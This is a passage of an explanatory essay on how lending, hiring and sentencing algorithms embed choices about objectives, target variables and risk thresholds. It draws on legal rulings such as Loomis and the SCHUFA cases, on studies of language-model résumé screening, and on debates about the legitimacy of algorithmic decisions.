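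The CFPB also worries that fear of liability will lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, and will discourage innovation. America's Credit Unions, in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, likewise expects the rule to reduce uncertainty for lenders. The worry about race has some basis, because a lender can't compare its models' effects on racial groups without estimating applicants' race. But a test of intention works better for a prejudiced loan officer than for an optimised model, because a computer searching for the most profitable lending rule can find one that harms a protected group without anyone intending it.

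Applicants can still bring some disparate-impact claims against lenders despite the new rule. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but this wouldn't overturn the Court's decision. For credit cards and car loans, applicants may have to rely on state law, which varies. State rules face challenges too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that New Jersey's rule pushes them towards decisions based on race.

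Opponents are also challenging the federal rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, and the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could still accept a disparate-impact claim under ECOA itself.

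The rule also limits lenders that want to pursue goals besides profit. ECOA allows special credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, but under the rule for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

### What a refused applicant can find out

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, the European term for disparate impact, even when it is unintended, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that a customer who is refused a loan on a bank's website can't see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. The customer needs that information to challenge the decision as indirect discrimination.

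In the United States, ECOA requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal, and the 2026 rule left this duty unchanged. Under Regulation B, a lender has to name the main factors, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt, and can't just tell applicants that their score was too low.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

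Credit agencies could argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their score, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank might not know enough to explain it.

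In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

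Both rulings interpret the current text of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change. A separate consumer credit directive, whose rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

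The American and European duties both help people correct mistakes and see what they could change, but neither clearly requires a lender to explain how it chose its cut-off. The applicant with a 20% risk might learn that a longer credit history would have got them the loan, but not that the lender would have approved them with their existing history if its objective had included the borrower's gains and losses.

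## What counts as a good candidate in a hiring model?

Employers have no outcome that settles who was a good hire, whereas lenders can at least agree that a missed payment is bad for them. A firm that wants a model to sort applications has to pick a target from the records it keeps, and each of those records reflects somebody's judgement. Nora's employer picked length of stay, but it had other options.

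### Five possible targets

| Target variable | Whose judgement the model preserves | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Past recruiters' choices | Recruiters reading résumés | People unlike those whom recruiters used to pick |
| Success at interview | Interviewers and hiring managers | People who interview badly or seem not to "fit" |
| Manager ratings | Supervisors | Staff whom supervisors underrate |
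| Sales | Customers, and whoever assigns the territories | Staff with poor territories or prejudiced customers |
| Length of stay | Whoever decided that turnover is the cost that matters | People with caring duties, long commutes or better offers elsewhere |

Recruiters' choices are the easiest target for a hiring model to predict because a firm has one for every application. Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example of the risk of learning from a firm's past recruitment. The company's engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had abandoned the project by 2017, and Reuters reported on it in 2018.

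Success at interview is available for far fewer people, and how it is defined matters. If the target is being hired rather than being offered the job, a strong applicant who turns the firm down for a better offer counts as a failure. Manager ratings are scarcer still. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a company where only 296 of nearly 49,000 past applicants had one. The paper also cites research in which managers wrongly rated women as having less potential than men.

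Sales figures look more objective, but a good salesperson in a poor district may sell less than a mediocre one in a rich district, and the figures don't measure help given to colleagues. Records of how long employees stayed usually omit why they left. If women left because of a hostile manager, a model trained on those records may give female applicants lower scores. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that poorer people may live further from work and arrive late because of traffic, so selecting for punctuality could disadvantage people with an immigrant background even if they do the job better than others.

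### Interviewing people to learn about them

Like a lender, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Li and colleagues tested a model that counts this uncertainty in favor of interviewing someone. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

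The researchers built two models with the same target, whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Both started from the same records, 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, of which 2,617 had led to interviews. The first model selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

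The uncertainty is larger for people whose features are rare in the past data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 9% with an uncertainty of 5. The first model ranks the 12% applicant higher. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of 15.9 and 18.8, so it ranks the other applicant higher because the firm would learn more from that interview. The bonus shrinks as the firm interviews more people with similar features.

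Li and colleagues then ran both models on 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of this pool.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
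| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The two models used the same data and the same definition of a good candidate. They differed only in whether the firm should value learning as well as immediate success, and that difference changed the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees almost sixfold.

The bonus rewards being unusual, which isn't the same as being disadvantaged. With it, the Asian share of those selected was 43%, compared with 57% under the recruiters. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63%, the white share fell from 33% to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. They also gave the model without the bonus a quota, so that its selections matched the make-up of the applicant pool. About 10% of the people it selected would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate, perhaps because the quota applied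 to each small batch of applicants regardless of who was in it.

The demographic figures are more certain than the hiring rates, because the researchers knew the background of everyone a model would have selected but had to estimate how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done. They based these estimates on similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data. That assumption has some support, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and people picked by strict recruiters did no better at interview than people picked by lenient ones.

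A separate test looked at borderline applicants, who were interviewed only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Among them, 8.5% of those given high scores by the model with the bonus were hired, compared with 6.3% of those given low scores. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the table but much smaller, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference. The researchers also saw no sign that either model improved as it gathered new outcomes over the 16 months, so the study doesn't show that exploration helped the model learn to choose better. It does suggest that this firm could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants without hiring a smaller share of its interviewees.

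Both models still preserve the interviewers' judgement. The researchers also compared recruiters' preferences with the performance ratings of 180 people the company had hired. Those whose résumés most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get a top rating.

### When a language model ranks the applicants

Li and colleagues could write each model's objective on one line, but a recruiter who asks a language model to pick the best ten of 200 applications can't do the same for the standard it applies. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters, or other models, prefer. Neither stage normally uses records of who turned out to be good at a particular job. The standard comes from what people have written about candidates, what the raters liked and how the recruiter worded the request, and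 perhaps none of those people set out to define a good candidate for this job.

The prompt gives the employer some control. The employer can write that forklift experience matters more than a degree, in words that an applicant could read and dispute. Most trained models don't offer this. But the prompt rarely specifies how much more the experience matters, and the model's training determines whatever the prompt leaves out.

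Researchers usually test hiring models for bias by changing the name on a résumé and leaving the rest alone. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change someone's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

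Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove such differences. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this stopped working when they made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender brought the gaps below 2.5 points. The two studies' results for Black men conflict, possibly because they used different models and prompts. An employer therefore can't assume that results from one model and prompt will hold for another.

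*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found little disparity in a model built specifically for hiring. In tests on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, the racial group this model selected least often had 96% of the success rate of the group it selected most often, compared with 81% for the best general-purpose language model. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells the specialised model. They also compared real applicants rather than otherwise identical résumés with different names, so some of the gap between racial groups could reflect differences in qualifications.

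A hiring model can treat every group alike and still judge candidates by a poor standard. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that language models favoured résumés they had written. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. No employer would define a good candidate as someone who uses the same language model, and a test that only changed the names on résumés would miss this preference.

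### What the law examines

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers there that rely substantially on an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check its results for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it. The auditor can calculate these ratios without knowing what the model predicts. Employers must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, which is closer to disclosing the model's objective, but they don't have to justify that choice.

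Compliance appears to be poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but violations have to be found first. A state comptroller's audit of December 2025 reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

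*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, also starts from a hiring model's results but could lead to scrutiny of its objective. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. In 2024 the judge let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make a software vendor liable for discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

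Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings of 10 November 2026, in which the company asks the court to end the group age claim and refuse wider claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data don't include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

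If the case gets past these questions, the employers' purpose becomes relevant. Under US employment law, a practice with a disparate impact by race or sex must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A court could therefore ask whether a factor such as length of stay has enough to do with the work. The test for age is easier to pass, because the defendant needs only a reasonable factor other than age, and saving money on turnover might well be one. Two of the disputed features measure how well an application fits the job advert, so a court might have to decide whether the advert describes what the job requires.

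Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. The act that replaced it focuses on notice instead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when an automated tool materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home or other important service.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong personal data, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the tool's output. Reviewers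 may find it hard not to defer to the tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice. When the advice favoured one racial group, people followed it up to 90% of the time.

The Colorado act doesn't expressly require anyone to name the target variable. Nora might learn that a program had used her work history and education, but not that "good" meant likely to stay. The reviewer would have a better chance of finding out, because the act entitles them to know the output's intended use and the main factors behind it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt.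 Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that the act voids contract clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these tools.

### The employer's goals and the applicant's other options

Employers can reasonably object to any closer look at their objectives. They pay the wages and bear the cost of a bad hire, and they usually know the job better than a court. Choosing sales over punctuality, or loyalty over brilliance, is part of running a business. Applicants also benefit when employers look for different things, because someone likely to leave after ten months is a poor choice for Nora's employer but may suit a firm with a ten-month project.

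That protection depends on firms choosing differently. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60% of the 100 largest US companies work with the hiring analytics firm HireVue, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If many of them apply the same standard, a person who fails it can lose access to much of the market, which is the harm Creel and Hellman object to. Language models could make this worse, since competing vendors may build their products on the same model. The employer's argument is also weaker when the employer has accepted a vendor's default goals, because those goals are not really its own.

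Firms that share a vendor may still use different standards. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. An applicant could also be rejected 100 times without one rule being responsible. The company in Li and colleagues' study rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés. If every employer did the same independently, about six in every 1,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time.

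Workday also says that the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employers used. To find out whether the features reduced anyone's chances, researchers would need to compare the success rates of all similar applicants, including those hired, at employers with the features on and off.

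## What view of punishment does a sentencing tool carry?

An employer can largely decide for itself what it wants from a recruit, but a judge has to sentence offenders for purposes that the law recognises, of which there are usually four. Retribution, or desert, means giving offenders the punishment they deserve for what they did. Deterrence means discouraging people from committing crimes. Incapacitation means preventing crimes by locking offenders up or supervising them closely, and rehabilitation means helping offenders to stop committing crimes. According to *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017), American states usually endorse all four aims without ranking them, and leave judges to balance them.

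### One aim out of four

Suppose two people commit the same burglary, and a tool puts one person's risk of reoffending at 20% and the other's at 60%. If they were equally to blame, they deserve the same punishment. A judge can learn little from the scores about how a sentence would deter other burglars. As in the tutoring example, the scores also don't show which person a treatment programme would help more. They are most relevant to incapacitation, because imprisoning the second person for a year would probably prevent more crime than imprisoning the first.

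Eaglin argues that the tools serve even this aim poorly. A judge who wants to protect the public needs to know how a particular sentence would change the danger a person poses, and no tool she examined accounts for sentence length. A judge can't work out from a 60% risk of arrest within two years whether four years in prison would leave the burglar more or less dangerous than two. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence.

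Green (2018), in *“Fair” Risk Assessments*, thinks the mismatch can change sentencing policy. Of the four aims, only incapacitation has been measured in a way that machine learning can use. A judge who receives a number for one aim and nothing comparable for the others may start to give that aim more weight. Suppose judges used to give both burglars 24 months, but once they see risk scores, they give one 18 months and the other 36. The state would have moved away from punishing equal crimes equally without any debate. Eaglin (2019), in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, worries more broadly that risk tools may also change the language in which people argue about punishment, and with it their ideas of justice.

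Some legislatures have voted for risk scores. Kentucky requires judges to consider them, and Pennsylvania's legislature told its sentencing commission to develop a tool. This answers part of Green's objection, but requiring judges to consider risk doesn't settle how much weight it should have relative to what the offender deserves.

A court can limit the effect by treating desert as a constraint, in Laufer and colleagues' sense. It might decide that any sentence from 18 to 30 months would be deserved for the burglary, and use risk only to choose within that range. Theories of punishment that combine desert with prevention permit this. The limit holds only if the judge sets the range without being swayed by the score.

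### How a defendant becomes "high risk"

Developers also make policy when they build the tool, and Eaglin traces their choices from the first records to the final label. Developers first choose a population of past offenders to study. Ohio's tool for people under community supervision was based on 681 adults from a study that covered 14 of the state's 88 counties. Pennsylvania's commission used 41,563 people from four of the state's 67 counties. The score a judge receives reflects how people with similar characteristics fared in those counties, where policing may have been quite different from policing in the defendant's own town.

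Developers must then define recidivism, or returning to crime. They could count arrests, formal charges, convictions, or returns to prison for breaking the conditions of release. Most tools count arrests. COMPAS, for instance, counts any arrest for a felony or misdemeanour. The team behind Ohio's tool considered convictions but chose arrests, largely because waiting for courts to finish cases would have lengthened the study. The developers of VRAG, a Canadian tool for predicting violence, used criminal charges because they thought convictions contained more measurement error. They also counted violence inside institutions if research assistants judged that it would have led to charges outside.

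There is a reasonable case for using arrests, because many crimes never lead to a conviction. But arrest records also include people who were never charged or were acquitted. Eaglin adds that US police arrest Black people disproportionately for drug offences, although drug use is similar across races. Indiana law doesn't let judges consider acquittals at sentencing, and Minnesota law excludes offences without a conviction, yet both states permit tools that count earlier arrests. Washington State avoided this conflict by building a tool that uses convictions.

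The prediction period matters too, because more people reoffend within three years than within one. Ohio's tools predict one year ahead, COMPAS about two, and VRAG five. Pennsylvania's commission followed people for three years.

The choice of predictors raises the question of what a judge may hold against someone. VRAG scores people partly on whether they lived with both biological parents until age 16. COMPAS includes money problems and crime in the family, and Virginia's tool includes age, gender, employment and marital status. US federal sentencing rules long excluded most facts of this kind, apart from criminal history. Such facts can also correlate with race. Eaglin cites research finding that one in 15 Black children has a parent in prison, compared with one in 111 white children. Karp (2023) argues that items about a defendant's attitudes and associates are only weakly correlated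 with reoffending, and that including them has made some tools less accurate.

Finally, someone decides where "high risk" begins. Eaglin points out that a 10% risk can be low, medium or high, depending on the cut-offs. Judges often can't tell what probability a rating represents, because the major tools report categories or points instead. Green (2020) reports in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that the highest category of one tool corresponds to a re-arrest rate of just 3.8%.

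An invented case shows how much these choices can matter. Hana has a conviction for theft, and a developer has records of 1,000 earlier defendants with the same characteristics. The tool rates risk as low below 15%, medium from 15% to just under 40%, and high from 40% upwards.

| What counts as recidivism | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, or return to prison for breaking conditions | 34% (medium) | 52% (high) |
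| Any arrest | 25% (medium) | 42% (high) |
| Any conviction | 12% (low) | 24% (medium) |
| Arrest for a violent offence | 3% (low) | 7% (low) |

All eight figures describe the same people, and all could be exactly right. Hana is high risk if the developer counts arrests over three years, but low risk if the developer counts convictions over one year. If the state lowers the threshold for "high risk" from 40% to 20%, she is high risk under five of the eight definitions instead of two.

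A careful developer would set different cut-offs for arrests and for convictions. Some tools rank people instead of using fixed percentages. COMPAS, for example, divides a population into ten equal groups. But the rank depends on who else is in that population. Hana might have a higher risk than 85% of people on probation, which would give her a score of 9, but a higher risk than only 45% of people leaving prison, which would give her a 5.

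### Eric Loomis and the trade secret

Wisconsin's highest court had to decide whether a judge may use such a score. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, saying he was the driver in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the two less serious charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

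The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

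Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy, because Northpointe kept the formula secret. It was based on the behaviour of a group, although he had a right to an individualised sentence. It also took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On accuracy, it said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. On individual treatment, it accepted that a sentence based mainly on COMPAS might be unlawful, but held that a score could help as one factor among several. Finally, it found that including gender made the predictions more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought a constitutional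 equal protection claim, so the court didn't consider whether accuracy can justify treating men and women differently.

The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

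These limits are hard to apply together. Under the ruling, judges may use a low score to divert someone from prison, and may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community. But if a low score keeps one offender out of prison, a similar offender with a high score goes to prison partly because of the high score.

The court also left much of COMPAS unexamined. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson recalled that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." The ruling did not address whether an arrest is the right measure of reoffending.

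The court relied heavily on the trial judge's statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) reply in *Making a Murderer* that to find out whether the score mattered, one should ask what the judge would have done with a low score, rather than with no score. A judge might well rule out probation with a high score or no score, yet hesitate to do so with a low one.

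### Where courts and prisons use the scores

Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists other states besides Wisconsin that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon. Colorado's law on these assessments covers only sex offenders.

Prison services use similar scores after sentencing. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the US federal prison service assesses prisoners with a tool called PATTERN. Prisoners with low scores can use credits from approved programmes to move to home confinement or supervised release sooner. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, the tool that Singh and Castillo studied.

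Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act doesn't ban tools that also use other information to assess the risk of reoffending, but it classes those used by law enforcement as high-risk, which brings extra duties. It therefore treats a tool that relies mainly on a person's convictions differently from one that relies on character alone.

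### Virginia's judges and the young

Virginia offers a test of Green's prediction that risk scores will lead judges to favour incapacitation. Its sentencing commission built one tool to identify low-risk non-violent offenders who could be given a sentence other than prison, and another for sex offenders. Judges saw the results but did not have to follow the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how sentences and later offending changed after the state adopted these tools.

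In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. These changes roughly cancelled out. According to a summary in the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), imprisonment did not fall overall, although the state had explicitly told judges that the tools were meant to reduce it. The researchers also detected no gain in public safety. They found racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

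Part of the explanation is that Virginia's judges systematically favoured leniency for young defendants. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft and have the same record, the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend, so a tool that includes age gives the younger defendant a higher risk score. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame and so deserving of less punishment.

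Stevenson and Doleac take this pattern as a sign that judges had aims besides preventing reoffending. If that were their only aim, the pattern would look like poor prediction. The interpretation is persuasive because the departures followed a recognised principle of sentencing. Researchers therefore can't measure judges' mistakes simply by counting their disagreements with a model. The judges' other aims also limit what a risk tool can achieve, since age is one of its most useful predictors.

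The evidence for Green's argument is mixed. The scores shifted punishment towards people with higher predicted risk, as he feared. But judges still considered at least one factor that the scores left out, and the scores' effect seems to have weakened over time.

Judges may also lack alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that 46% of the offenders who qualified for assessment with the non-violent tool scored as low risk. Of those, 42% received an alternative to prison, or about one in five of everyone who qualified. In a survey it reports, a strong majority of Virginia's judges agreed that sentencing should take account of eligible offenders' risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said that their area had too few alternatives to prison, a shortage that a better score would not fix.

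### When prison makes the score come true

A high score can also help cause the crime it predicts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record whom police arrest for possessing drugs with intent to sell. A tool rates him high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner extorts money from him, so he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who owes the gang money. The forecast was correct, but he might never have met the gang if the judge had given him probation.

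This can happen only if the score influences the sentence, as it did in Virginia, and prison makes the person more likely to offend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite research suggesting that imprisonment can have this effect, for example by cutting family ties and making it harder to find work. They don't identify a real case like Terrell's, and say that in practice the causes would be hard to trace. It is therefore unclear how common such cases are, and this probably varies between prisons and between prisoners.

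The records would seem to confirm the forecast, as with the hospital that withheld treatment from patients with low predicted survival. If 30% of people like Terrell reoffend after probation and 50% after prison, a tool that rates them all at 50% will appear perfectly calibrated once judges send them all to prison. Judges' past prejudices can have the same effect. If judges once imprisoned people with some irrelevant characteristic more often, and prison made those people more likely to reoffend, the characteristic will now predict reoffending in the records.

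Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to supply at least two forecasts for each defendant, one for prison and one for an alternative such as probation. Terrell's judge would then see forecasts of 50% and 30%, and could ask whether prison was worth the difference. Developers would have to overcome decision dependency to estimate both figures, but the proposal would give judges something closer to what Eaglin says they need.

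### Judges predict too

Defenders of risk tools reply that judges have always made predictions. When Loomis's judge cited his history on supervision, he was forecasting how Loomis would behave next time. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that criminal courts have often left such questions to "a judge's intuition", without tested facts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that a judge's unaided forecast can also make itself come true by sending someone to prison. A forecast in a judge's head is also harder to examine than a formula. Narayanan cites a simulation of bail decisions that suggests a model can predict better than judges, too.

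This is a good reason to test predictions, which a formula makes possible. It is less certain that the tools make sentencing consistent. The same answers always produce the same score, but staff often have to interpret the questions. Green cites a study in which staff played down risk factors for minority defendants accused of minor offences, but played them up in sexual and violent cases. In 2016 New York refused a prisoner parole after an official recorded that he had notable disciplinary issues, although he had committed no infraction in ten years. Tools that rely only on official records reduce this problem. Judges add more variation when they decide what to do with the score, and *Judging Risk* found that Virginia's judges differed extremely widely in how they used the same tool.

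Using a formula does not guarantee that the reasons for a sentence are public. "Three strikes" laws and sentencing tables also rest partly on prediction, but as Eaglin notes, their rules are public, while those of COMPAS are not. The secrecy may not make COMPAS much more accurate. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A state could publish those four facts and their weights, and defendants could then dispute whether they deserve more time in prison for being young or male.

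## Can an optimal decision be politically legitimate?

A state that published its sentencing formula would still need the right to sentence people by it. The state may not gain that right even if its formula predicts better than any other.

Arguments about decision algorithms often confuse three questions: whether a decision is good, whether the decision-maker had the right to make it, and whether people accept it. The answers can differ. A jury that acquits a guilty burglar makes a mistake, but the court still has the right to free him. A neighbour who locks the burglar in a cellar may prevent another burglary, but has no right to imprison him. Public acceptance doesn't establish a right either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light. They add that people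 may be especially bad at judging decision algorithms, because the software seems objective and its owners often keep it secret.

Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a decision. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, explains how the philosopher David Estlund separates it from authority. For Estlund, a state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands create duties. A court could therefore be entitled to detain a defendant who has no duty to cooperate. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, considers legitimacy more central to judging political power. Legitimacy also fits decision algorithms better, because institutions mostly use algorithms to do things to people, such as refusing a loan or lengthening a sentence, rather than to give orders.

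### Can better results give someone the right to decide?

Joseph Raz's influential account of authority relies heavily on results. He argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Drivers at a jammed junction, for example, all have reason to get through safely. If they do this better by following a police officer's signals, they should obey the signals instead of weighing each one against their own opinion. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry.

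A judge deciding bail already has a reason to release people who will return to court. If a tool predicts who will return better than she does, Raz's test seems to imply that she should follow the tool.

The best-known evidence that a tool could do better comes from a 2018 study of New York City cases by Jon Kleinberg and others, which Narayanan cites. They used records of about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release someone before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers chose to predict that risk.

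As with refused loan applicants, the records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who had received similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. Detaining those ten would match the strict judge's detention rate with three fewer missed court dates. The records contain every outcome needed for this comparison because the lenient judge released all 90.

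The 24.7% cut in crime that Narayanan cites is really a cut in missed court dates. It comes from a simulation that re-ranks all defendants and assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If the city instead accepted the same number of missed court dates as before, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people.

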